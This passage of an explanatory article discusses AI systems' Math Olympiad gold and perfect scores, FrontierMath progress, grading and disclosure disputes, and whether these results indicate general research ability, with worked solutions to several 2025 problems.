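# What AI's Olympiad gold medals and FrontierMath scores say about general research ability

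## What are the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the dispute over them?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly competition for high-school students, and FrontierMath is a collection of very hard math problems used to test AI systems. In July 2025, experimental AI models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the Olympiad's gold-medal score. Between late 2024 and September 2026, the best FrontierMath scores rose from under 2% to near the maximum. Few people dispute that this is fast progress in mathematics, but there is disagreement over how much it shows about general research ability, which is the ability to choose questions, devise methods and judge results across fields, including fields where results can't be checked automatically.

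### The Olympiad

Seven countries took part in the first Olympiad, held in Romania in 1959, and 110 sent teams in 2025. A team has up to six students, all under 20 and not yet at university. They work alone on six problems, without books, calculators or computers. They get three problems on each of two consecutive days, with four and a half hours a day to solve them. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging). According to the IMO, countries propose problems in advance and a jury of team leaders picks the final six. Each day's problems usually run from easier to harder, so very few students solve Problems 3 and 6.

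Every solution is a written proof. The host's graders, called coordinators, mark it against an agreed scheme. The student's team leaders mark it separately, and the two sides then settle on a whole number from 0 to 7, so a perfect score on the six problems is 42 points. Some problems ask for a number or a formula, but the marks are for the argument. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, pointed out before the 2025 contest that a correct answer without a proof earns at most one point.

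Medals depend on rank. Under IMO's *Regulations*, normally no more than half of the contestants win one, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so the cutoffs change from year to year. According to IMO's *Results*, gold required 24 points in 2021, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, when 72 of 630 contestants won it. An AI system that reaches the gold score has done as well as roughly the top tenth of the teenagers competing on the same six problems. Epoch AI called medals "a fickle metric" for AI because people and machines find different problems hard, and only human scores affect the cutoff. To compare problems, many people use the MOHS rating, a subjective difficulty scale by the Olympiad coach Evan Chen. Its ratings for the 2025 paper run from 5 (easy) to 50 (brutal).

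### The 2024 silver medal

The first medal-level result by AI came a year before the golds. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported 28 points on that year's paper, one point short of gold. The company's AlphaProof system solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, and its AlphaGeometry 2 system solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal (often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics), and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, scored the solutions and gave full marks to all four.

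AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Ordinary proofs leave gaps for a trained reader to fill, but a formal proof breaks the argument into steps so basic that checking them is mechanical, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. Google DeepMind first had a language model translate about a million ordinary problems into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them by searching over possible next steps, and each proof that passed the check went back into its training so that it could attempt harder problems in the next round. No person had to check the proofs during this process. However, Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, and a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the intended problem, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*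 describes.

The comparison with students was loose. People translated the six problems into Lean by hand before the systems started, and the systems took between a few minutes and three days per problem. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest, on variations of the problems that it generated itself. Epoch AI thought the extra time mattered little, since engineers can usually speed up a working system later. It cared more about how AlphaProof had solved Problem 6, the hardest of the six, which only five students solved.

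Problem 6 concerns a function that satisfies a certain condition. A human solver proves general properties of such a function and builds on them. AlphaProof instead applied the condition repeatedly until it had a long case-by-case argument. The argument is correct, but Epoch AI judged that this approach would not work on most interesting problems. The two combinatorics problems had no solution of that sort, and AlphaProof failed to solve them. This is one analyst's reading of a single exam paper, but it shows why the score alone did little to settle the dispute.

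### FrontierMath, and what separates a contest from research

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes a benchmark of several hundred unpublished problems that Epoch AI runs with support from OpenAI. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. The problems are closed-answer, which means a program compares the final answer with a stored one and ignores the reasoning. A held-out set is a group of problems whose solutions the benchmark's owner withholds from the developers whose models it tests. In May 2026 Epoch AI disclosed that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and it promised corrected scores.

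An Olympiad problem, a FrontierMath problem and an unsolved research question demand different things of a solver. In Problem 4 of the 2024 Olympiad, for example, contestants had to prove that two angles in a figure built from a triangle and its inscribed circle always add up to 180 degrees. Adding one well-chosen point to the figure creates several pairs of similar triangles, from which the result follows. AlphaGeometry 2 found such a point and finished in 19 seconds. The problem's setters and the students all knew beforehand that a proof existed and that a student could write it down within the session, so the students could give up on any approach that grew too long.

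One example of a closed-answer problem is to count the ways 32 dominoes can cover a chessboard. (FrontierMath's own questions are secret and far harder.) The answer is 12,988,816, which nobody would guess and a marker can confirm at a glance. But a solver can find it by deriving a formula, programming a computer to count, or extending a pattern it cannot justify, and all of these earn the same mark.

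An open problem is a mathematical question with no known solution. A small one asks for three whole numbers, positive or negative, whose cubes add up to 114. The same question is easy for 29, since 27 + 1 + 1 = 29. A note from Epoch AI in August 2026 listed no known solution for 114. A standard estimate gives about 2.3 solutions among numbers of up to 17 digits, but the expected count grows so slowly with the size of the numbers that finding none is only weak evidence that none exist. A proposed solution could be checked with a few seconds of arithmetic. Most famous open problems are harder to check because they ask for a proof, and someone has to check the whole argument. The solver also can't assume that a short proof exists, or that anyone has yet invented the tools for it.

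### How the systems reach their answers

Most of the models at the centre of the dispute are reasoning models. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A reasoning model is a language model with further training to write out a long chain of working before it answers. Much of that training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model tries a task many times and receives a reward when an automatic check accepts the result.

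A verifier is whatever judges an answer or proof, such as an answer key, Lean, another model or a human grader. For certain open problems, Epoch AI also builds verifiers that are programs able to test a proposed solution, even though nobody has found a correct one yet. The choice of verifier affects what a model learns. An answer key checks only the final answer, and Epoch AI gave this as a reason why language models in early 2025 were much better at finding answers than at writing proofs.

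Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while working on a problem, rather than during training. Developers can increase it by letting the model write for longer, running it many times, or having many copies work together. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, reports that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to reach their proposed solution of a famous problem about fluid flow. Performance also depends on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, repeated attempts or a way to check its own work. In the tests of open problems described in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), the scaffold lets models run Python code, use a command line and search the web. Each model gets four attempts at a problem, with up to one million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt.

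Repeated attempts can raise a score a great deal. The usual measure is pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and its attempts are independent, its expected pass@1 is 30% and its expected pass@4 is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Comparing two scores, or a score with a student's single sitting, therefore requires knowing how many attempts, how much computing power and which tools each result involved.

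### From 2024 to autumn 2026

During 2026, attention moved from contests and benchmarks to open problems, especially the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute named these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Mathematicians had solved only one before September 2026. Most of the later dates come from Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* and *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

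- **July 2024:** AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reach the Olympiad's silver-medal score.
- **Late 2024:** The best models solve under 2% of the new FrontierMath benchmark.
- **July 2025:** Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach the gold-medal score.
- **May 2026:** An OpenAI model disproves a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane.
- **8 September 2026:** OpenAI releases a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium problem about fluid flow.
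- **September 2026:** The best FrontierMath scores come close to the maximum.
- **6 October 2026:** OpenAI publishes hundreds of results at once.
- **26 October 2026:** OpenAI announces results on three more long-standing problems, including part of the Millennium problem on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics.
- **20 November 2026:** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers, which he produced with the company's model Claude.
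- **21 November 2026:** Two independent groups confirm the Lean version of that proof.

### The rival readings

Some people take these results as a sign that AI is close to doing every kind of research. Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer at Meta, argued after the Riemann proof that AI had passed the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major human field. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he granted that other fields also need specialist knowledge and context, but said that the models were not limited by a lack of raw intelligence in those fields. He expects the models to automate AI research and to speed up biology and economics.

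Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, raises a similar alarm in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, based on the history of predictions. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems, and he has no patience with people who now choose a later sign. His complaint is fair against anyone who once held that view, but it doesn't explain how skill at proofs would turn into skill at, say, designing a clinical trial. This reading requires transfer, which is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another.

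On the opposing reading, the results show what training achieves when answers can be checked easily and reliably, and they are poor evidence about fields where a verdict takes years or experts dispute it. Few domains test reasoning as clearly as mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, because software can verify the answers. That also makes mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning. The astrophysicist Adam Frank, in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026), accepts the recent results as a real achievement but stresses that people gave the systems both the problems and the history of earlier work on them.

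NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, asked how superintelligence could have arrived when no car can drive itself under all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice. Others replied that driverless cars already carry paying passengers, and that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. LeCun's example counts against the claim that AI now surpasses people at everything, but it is less relevant to research that someone can do at a desk.

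Under a middle view, AI may take over much of mathematics while other research lags. Understanding AI considers the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, because their kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond abstract domains like mathematics and coding. Parts of mathematics might also lag. The Live Science opinion article *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* distinguishes proving a result from judging which questions and answers matter, and expects humans to keep doing the judging.

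A timeline is a forecast of when AI will match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Short timelines put this a few years away, and long ones put it decades away. The middle reading may not favour long timelines. Understanding AI argues that proving theorems seems similar to the mathematical optimisation that goes into better AI models, so a skill confined to such work could still speed up AI development.

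## What did the AI systems do at the 2025 Olympiad?

On 19 July 2025, the day the Olympiad ended in Australia, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had solved Problems 1 to 5 and earned 35 of the 42 points. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score on the same five problems for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which the model explores several solutions before it answers. The gold cutoff was 35 points, so either system would have had a silver-medal score if it had lost one point on any of the five proofs.

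The conditions were much closer to the students' than they had been for AlphaProof in 2024. Alexander Wei, who led the OpenAI work, said in an announcement reproduced in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) that the model read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes the same time limit for DeepMind's system. That system also worked in ordinary language from start to finish, so nobody had to translate the problems into Lean for either model. The problems were also new to the models. Wei's colleague Noam Brown said in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level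 Math* that the team waited for the problems to appear after the students had finished before starting the model.

Neither system solved Problem 6, a combinatorics problem and the only one of the six that Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) rates as hard. Only six of the 630 students earned all seven points on it, and 55 more earned partial credit, according to Willison's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). OpenAI spent a lot of computing power on the problem, and its model finally returned "no answer". The team took this as a good sign, because mathematicians had complained to Brown that earlier reasoning models produced convincing but wrong answers when they were stuck. This is only one problem, though, and Brown claimed only that the new model acknowledged failure more often. Wei thought that hard combinatorics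 problems require leaps of insight, and that the models do better on proofs made up of many smaller steps.

### Who graded the proofs

OpenAI arranged its own grading. It hired former Olympiad medallists from outside the company. Three of them marked each proof, and a score became final only when all three agreed. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, adds that the grading was reportedly blind, but that several people with inside knowledge questioned a result the company had graded itself. OpenAI's best defence is probably that it published the proofs, so any competent reader could check them for mistakes. It published them in the model's own wording, which Wei called "a little atrocious". The team considered posting a version that ChatGPT had rewritten for readability, but decided the originals would be more transparent.

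The Olympiad's coordinators marked DeepMind's proofs by the same criteria they used for the students. Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, confirmed the 35 points and called the solutions "astonishing in many respects". He said the graders had found them clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

This confirmation covered only the text of the solutions. Luong and Lockhart state in their announcement that the IMO did not review the system, the processes or the underlying model. According to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, the organisers could not confirm how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had been involved. The coordinators also could not know how many drafts preceded each submitted proof. Official grading therefore makes DeepMind's score more trustworthy than OpenAI's, but only as a mark for five written proofs.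 The public has only each company's word for how the proofs were produced, because the systems had no invigilator, as the students did. Nothing suggests that either company broke the rules it described.

### What the laboratories disclosed

The two companies described their methods in general terms and gave few numbers.

| | OpenAI's model | Gemini Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Training | New reinforcement learning methods for tasks whose results are hard to verify | New reinforcement learning methods, with data on multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving |
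| Special mathematical material | "Very little IMO-specific work"; no account of the data | A curated collection of high-quality solutions |
| Prompting | No details | General hints and tips on how to approach Olympiad problems |
| Parallel attempts | Parallel computing with several agents; no number | "Parallel thinking"; no number |
| Selection of the final proof | No details | Combines possible solutions before answering; no account of how |
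| Computing power | Hours of working; no total | Within the 4.5-hour limit; no total |

The missing numbers on parallel attempts matter because the contest limits only time. In the four and a half hours a student gets, a company can run as many copies of a model as it can pay for. Even if a single attempt has only a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof. The system would still have to pick out the correct proof without an answer key, which is itself hard. A score of 35 doesn't distinguish a system that gets there with 300 attempts and good selection from a model that usually solves the problem the first time. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the team probably couldn't go into much detail about its parallel techniques.

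### How general was "general-purpose"?

Above all, OpenAI claimed that it had not built a system specifically for mathematics. Wei attributed the result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute. Brown contrasted the work with his earlier projects on poker and the board game Diplomacy, where researchers spent years on a program that could do only one thing. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) quotes another OpenAI researcher, Jerry Tworek, who said that the model had received "very little IMO-specific work" and that the same reinforcement learning system was behind the company's new ChatGPT agent and its strong result in a programming contest.

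DeepMind describes more preparation for the Olympiad than OpenAI does. Besides mentioning the theorem-proving data, the collection of solutions and the hints, Luong and Lockhart thank about fifty experts by name for providing data and evaluations. Willison pointed out this difference on the day of the announcement. If both descriptions are accurate, OpenAI's 35 points are better evidence of general ability than DeepMind's, because they depended less on preparation for this one exam.

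That conclusion calls for some caution, because a general-purpose method can still train a model on an enormous amount of competition mathematics, and OpenAI did not publish what its training data contained. OpenAI's core team of three also spent a couple of months on a final push for this Olympiad and read many of the model's proofs during testing. DeepMind also started from a general language model, and most contestants have studied old solutions and collected advice before they arrive. The two systems may be more alike than the announcements made them seem.

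When the interviewer asked whether being great at competition mathematics makes a model great at everything else, Wei answered that the team had been developing better reinforcement learning techniques and hoped to use them in other domains. He was talking about using the same training methods elsewhere, not claiming that skill in mathematics transfers to other tasks. Brown said that applying the methods more widely was still to come.

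Wei was also the most cautious about what the medal meant for research. An Olympiad problem takes a gifted student about an hour and a half. He estimated that a research result takes the same sort of person, as an adult, around 1,500 hours, and in July 2025 he thought the Millennium problems were still very far away. His comparison of working times was reasonable, but it turned out to be a poor guide to how long AI would need, given the results of autumn 2026.

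### The dispute over the announcement

The Express Tribune reported that the 2025 contest was the first at which the organisers officially coordinated with AI developers. Judges certified the participating companies' results, and the IMO asked those companies to publish on 28 July, after the students had received their week of attention. Harmonic, which builds AI for formal mathematics, made this request public on 20 July, one day after OpenAI announced its score.

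Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) notes that Google had officially entered and OpenAI, the other gold-level laboratory, had not. According to Brown, whose posts Willison reproduces, the IMO had emailed OpenAI about two months earlier to offer a version of the contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language, and Brown said that nobody ever offered it a natural-language option. DeepMind's entry shows that official grading of natural-language proofs was possible.

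Brown said that a board member he spoke to before the announcement had asked OpenAI to wait until after the award ceremony, and that OpenAI had done so. Edwards reports an Olympiad coordinator's conflicting claim that OpenAI announced before the closing ceremony, along with the judgement that its conduct was "rude and inappropriate". Edwards also wrote that OpenAI appeared to have violated an embargo agreement, but it is doubtful that OpenAI had agreed to the later date, because Brown and the coordinator both said it was not in the group working with the IMO.

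Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, said the company had waited out of respect for the board's request and for the students, and had then received permission to publish on 21 July. The dispute over manners and publicity does not affect whether the proofs are correct, but it meant the public had only a self-graded result for two days.

### Formal proofs and the first open models

Harmonic waited until 28 July to report Lean proofs of five of the six problems. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, entered Seed-Prover, which also works in Lean. ByteDance says the system earned 30 points over three days, a silver-medal score, and completed a fifth problem after the contest. Lean checks proofs automatically, so there is little to dispute in the grading of either entry.

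Later in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes proofs in ordinary language, and reported a gold-level score on the 2025 problems. Its weights are open, so anyone can download and run it. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, outlines the design. DeepSeek trained one model to write proofs, another to check them, and a third to check the checker's verdicts, and then used a great deal of test-time compute on checking. The paper also cites work by Huang and Yang, who reached the gold level in 2025 with publicly available models by adding a scaffold that checks each proof and sends it back for revision. Public models had fallen short of bronze on the same problems without this scaffold, so much of the ability seems to come from the software around the model.

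### Perfect scores in 2026

The next Olympiad took place in Shanghai, with exams on 15 and 16 July 2026. Gold required 29 points, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that seven of the 666 contestants achieved full marks. It also reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote), claimed full marks for their AI systems, Celia and dots-note-3.0 respectively.

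The companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. The rules, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reports them, also barred people from giving hints, editing answers or choosing among several solutions. Xiaohongshu said it submitted its solutions to the organisers for grading, and Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) states that the organisers evaluated both systems. None of these three reports quotes an organiser on either score, but in 2025 Dolinar vouched for DeepMind's by name. An official process for AI entries did exist, since NVIDIA's researchers describe taking part in it, but the perfect scores rest on the companies' statements and on press reports of them.

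Disclosure was no better than the year before. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, neither company had published enough to compare model size, computing power or number of attempts. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) reports that Xiaohongshu's laboratory built an internal scaffold around a branch of its model, which generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The 2025 gold medallists worked without tools, so the scores of 35 and 42 points come from different conditions, models and exams.

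Other perfect scores came from outside the official process. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, said that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the start-up Axiom Math had each scored 42 in a test he ran himself. According to Jurnalul, AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude did the grading. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) used a more careful procedure. It gave seven points for a complete proof and zero if any essential step was missing, had a different AI model audit each proof, and had three past medallists review the audits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems. Changing the scaffold also raised the score of a weaker model, GLM 5.2, from 20.7 points with its maker's own coding agent to 32.0 with AutoFyn. At the 2026 cutoffs, that would move it from bronze to gold.

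*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports solving formalised versions of all six problems with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and, separately, with Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3. These results are also self-reported, but the solutions were graded strictly pass or fail. With either model, the same workflow also reached the 2026 gold cutoffs on the physics, chemistry and programming Olympiad problems.

NVIDIA's entry scored much lower than the perfect claims and is far more informative. It received 30 points from official graders, one above the gold cutoff, with full marks on Problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 and a single point each on Problems 3 and 6. The same total would have fallen short of gold in 2025. Moshkov and colleagues explain how the system, which had no tools, formal prover or internet access, produced each proof:

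1. Three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model, two of them with extra training on proofs, together wrote 384 attempts at a problem. Eight different prompts steered them towards different strategies, such as proving smaller results first or searching for counterexamples.
2. Two of the versions then judged every attempt, eight times each. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements rated it complete and correct.
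3. If no proof passed, the system took up to 16 of the best attempts, added the judges' criticisms and asked for 192 revisions. It could repeat this until it had completed eight rounds.
4. All three versions scored each surviving proof 16 times on the Olympiad's scale of 0 to 7, and the system submitted the one with the highest average.

The whole competition run generated about 2.31 billion tokens and used 4,800 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one high-end AI chip for 200 days. The system finished each of its four correct proofs within 76 minutes of the start of the session. More time helped only a little. The researchers let the search continue past the deadline, and after nearly eight and a half hours it produced a better attempt at Problem 6, which independent mathematicians unofficially gave four points out of seven. Problem 3 did not improve. These figures give an idea of how much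 computing a gold-level score within the students' time limit can require, though they don't show how much OpenAI or DeepMind used in 2025.

The run also showed a weakness in using models to grade proofs. The system's own judges and a separate panel of AI models both gave it roughly 32 points, two more than the official graders did. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the models gave credit to arguments that the human graders considered nearly worthless. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot. If so, adding more AI judges would not remove it. This is a reason to trust Das's perfect scores, which no human graders checked, less than a mark from the coordinators.

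## How much did the 2025 Olympiad problems reveal?

A score of 35 shows how many problems a system solved, but not how hard they were. Greg Burnham, who analysed the contest for Epoch AI, argued in August 2025 that the two gold scores revealed little about progress in capability, mainly because the mix of problems was unlucky. The five problems that both systems solved were no harder than problems AI had already solved, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. He left open the possibility that the new models might have new abilities that this exam could not show.

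### The gap between 25 and 50

Burnham's case begins with the MOHS ratings. According to Chen (2025), in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, 25 marks a medium problem, the lowest rating at which team members from top countries could conceivably have difficulty. A rating of 40 means that even experienced countries should not get full marks from the whole team. The "brutal" problems at 50 are among the hardest ever set, and typically fewer than about five students solve them. An Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The ratings for the 2024 and 2025 papers show how unusual 2025 was:

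| Paper | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 25 | 45 | 10 | 35 | 40 |
| 2025 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 50 |

Chen's ratings go back to 2000, and the only paper besides 2025's with at least five problems rated 25 or below is from 2001. Only two earlier problems, from 2007 and 2020, are rated 50.

Because of the gap, a system that solves everything rated up to 30 and one that solves everything rated up to 45 would both score 35 points on the 2025 paper. On the 2024 paper, the weaker system would solve three problems for 21 points, and the stronger one would get all 42. The 2025 result is consistent with a limit anywhere from 25 to just below 50, which covers most of the range between a good contestant and an exceptional one.

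AI had also reached the lower end of that range before. Google announced in May 2025 that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Burnham would have liked to see the new models try something like Problem 5 of 2024, which is rated 35 and in his view requires creativity. The public version of Deep Think, not the one that won gold, got that problem wrong all six times he tried it.

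The ratings are a rough tool for this purpose. In *MOHS was a mistake* (2024), a post he wrote as vEnhance, Chen complained that his students can't think clearly when they argue about difficulty. He rates problems for well-trained students and counts long, routine calculation as part of the difficulty, though such work may be easy for a machine.

People also disagree about which problems are hard. *Notes on IMO 2025* (2026), whose author had never competed in an Olympiad, reports solutions to Problems 1, 4 and 6, but not Problem 3. *Some solutions to problems from the 2025 IMO* solves Problems 1, 3 and 4 and calls Problem 3 "incredibly difficult". Burnham therefore also read the problems and the AI proofs himself.

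### Problem 3, where the obvious substitutions work

Problem 3 had the highest difficulty rating of the five that the models solved. It concerns functions f from positive integers to positive integers such that f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)ᶠ⁽ᵃ⁾ for all a and b. Contestants had to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every such function and every n. Because the condition holds for all a and b, a solver can substitute any positive integers, and primes are a natural choice in a question about divisibility.

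1. Put b = a. Then f(a) divides aᵃ − f(a)ᶠ⁽ᵃ⁾. It also divides the second term, so it must divide aᵃ. For a prime p, this means that f(p) is either 1 or a power of p.
2. Suppose f(p) is not 1, and put a = p. Fermat's little theorem says that b and bᵖ leave the same remainder on division by p, and it reduces the condition to "p divides b − f(b) for every b". If infinitely many primes behave this way, b − f(b) has infinitely many prime divisors, so it is zero and f(b) = b for every b. If only finitely many do, every larger prime q has f(q) = 1, and p divides q − 1. That is possible for p = 2 but not for an odd p, since some large primes leave a remainder other than 1. So, apart from the function f(n) = n, every solution has f(p) = 1 for all odd primes p.
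3. In this remaining case, suppose an odd prime r divides f(n). Put a = n and b = r. Since f(r) = 1, r would have to divide rⁿ − 1, which is impossible because r divides rⁿ. So f(n) has no odd prime factors and is a power of 2.
4. If n is odd, f(n) divides the odd number nⁿ and must be 1. If n is even, put b = 3, so that f(n) divides 3ⁿ − 1. The largest power of 2 that divides 3ⁿ − 1 is four times the largest that divides n. Hence f(n) ≤ 4n.
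5. To show that 4 is necessary, let f(n) be 1 for odd n, 16 for n = 4, and 2 for every other even n. This function satisfies the condition, and f(4) is 4 × 4. The answer is c = 4.

Both gold-level systems followed this path with minor variations, as did Chen's own solution. A student still has to carry out each step correctly, but trying small or prime values usually suggests the next step. According to Burnham, language models had been good at this kind of work for some time.

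### Problem 1, where the models lacked a picture

The problem that people found easiest was more revealing. It concerns a triangle of dots, the points (a, b) where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b ≤ n + 1. Exactly n lines must cover all the dots. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle, and the task is to find how many of the n lines can be sunny.

A line that doesn't run along a side can hit at most two of the dots on the triangle's edge. The edge has 3n − 3 dots, so n such lines would cover at most 2n of them, which is too few once n is 4 or more. So at least one line must run along a side. Removing that line and its dots leaves a triangle one size smaller, with one line fewer and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this until n = 3 leaves six dots. Three lines can cover these with zero, one or three sunny lines, and a short check of cases rules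 out two, so the answer is the same for every n.

Chen's solution explains in one sentence that removing a side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, while the models' proofs used paragraphs of algebra. To do this step in symbols, a solver has to remove the dots on the line a = 1, replace a by a − 1 for the rest, check that the new coordinates satisfy the condition for n − 1, and confirm that the shift doesn't change any line's direction. The other two sides need similar arguments. Burnham suspects that the models lack the spatial intuition that makes this obvious to people, and that they needed extra thinking time to find the algebraic route. The proofs are correct, but they suggest that the models use extra computation to get around a weakness, which is useful in a contest but isn't what Burnham meant by creativity.

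### Problem 6, where even the answer is hard to guess

Problem 6 in Art of Problem Solving's *2025 IMO Problems* takes no advanced mathematics to understand. The task is to find the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square.

The natural first try is to leave the diagonal uncovered. Each row then needs one strip to the left of the gap and one to the right, except for the first and last rows, which need only one strip each. This makes 2 × 2025 − 2 = 4,048 tiles. Small cases seem to support the formula, because grids with sides of 2 and 3 really do need two and four tiles. For a 4 × 4 grid it predicts six, but five are enough. Here each letter is a tile and each dot an uncovered square:

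```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

The best arrangement for 2025, which is 45², extends this pinwheel. It has 44² = 1,936 square tiles in the interior and 4 × 44 = 176 smaller ones along the edges, for a total of 2,112, just over half the natural guess. A solver has to think of scattering the gaps in this way and then prove that no other arrangement uses fewer tiles. Burnham considers the problem very demanding in its need for general truths, new ideas and many steps. As far as he could tell, no language model found even the correct number of tiles.

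Gemini 2.5 Pro, running in a scaffold described below, took the naive approach and wrongly answered 4,048. Its attempted proof that fewer tiles were impossible assumed that every tile lies either wholly to the left of the gaps in its rows or wholly to the right. Tile C in the small grid is a counterexample, because it is to the left of the gap in the second row and to the right of the gap in the third.

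### What the public models scored

MathArena, a project based at ETH Zurich and the Sofia institute INSAIT, gave the same six problems to models that anyone could use. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly generous test. For each answer, a model wrote 32 proofs, judged them against each other in a knockout tournament, and submitted only the winner. Each model attempted all six problems four times, so it wrote 768 proofs to submit 24. Expert graders drew up their own marking scheme, since the Olympiad does not usually publish one. Two of them independently marked each submitted proof without knowing which model wrote it.

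The table gives average points out of seven on each problem, and the cost of one run through the paper.

| Problem | MOHS rating | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | Grok 4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| P2 | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| P3 | 25 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| P4 | 15 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
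| P5 | 15 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| P6 | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | | 16.0 | 13.3 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Cost | | $54 | $108 | $56 | $26 | $132 | $15 |

None of the models reached the 19 points needed for bronze, and the best, GPT-5, came out only after the contest. Using a tournament to select proofs helped a great deal. One judge who looked at some of the unselected proofs estimated that scores would probably have been below 10% without it. When Gemini failed to find a proof, it often cited theorems that don't exist, and Grok 4 often gave an answer with hardly any argument.

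Burnham saw some support for his view in these results. Gemini, which was publicly available before the Olympiad, had solved Problem 3 in one of its four runs and come close on Problems 4 and 5, so the experimental models had little room to show anything new. But the average scores also weaken his use of the ratings. Gemini did best on the problem that Chen rated hardest of the first five, while no model averaged even half a point on Problem 2, a geometry problem rated only 20. Nearly all of the models failed Problem 1, which was rated 5. The ratings clearly don't track how hard the problems are for these models, so success on a problem rated 30 on another exam isn't enough to infer that Problems 1 and 2 were already within reach.

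### Could a scaffold have done it?

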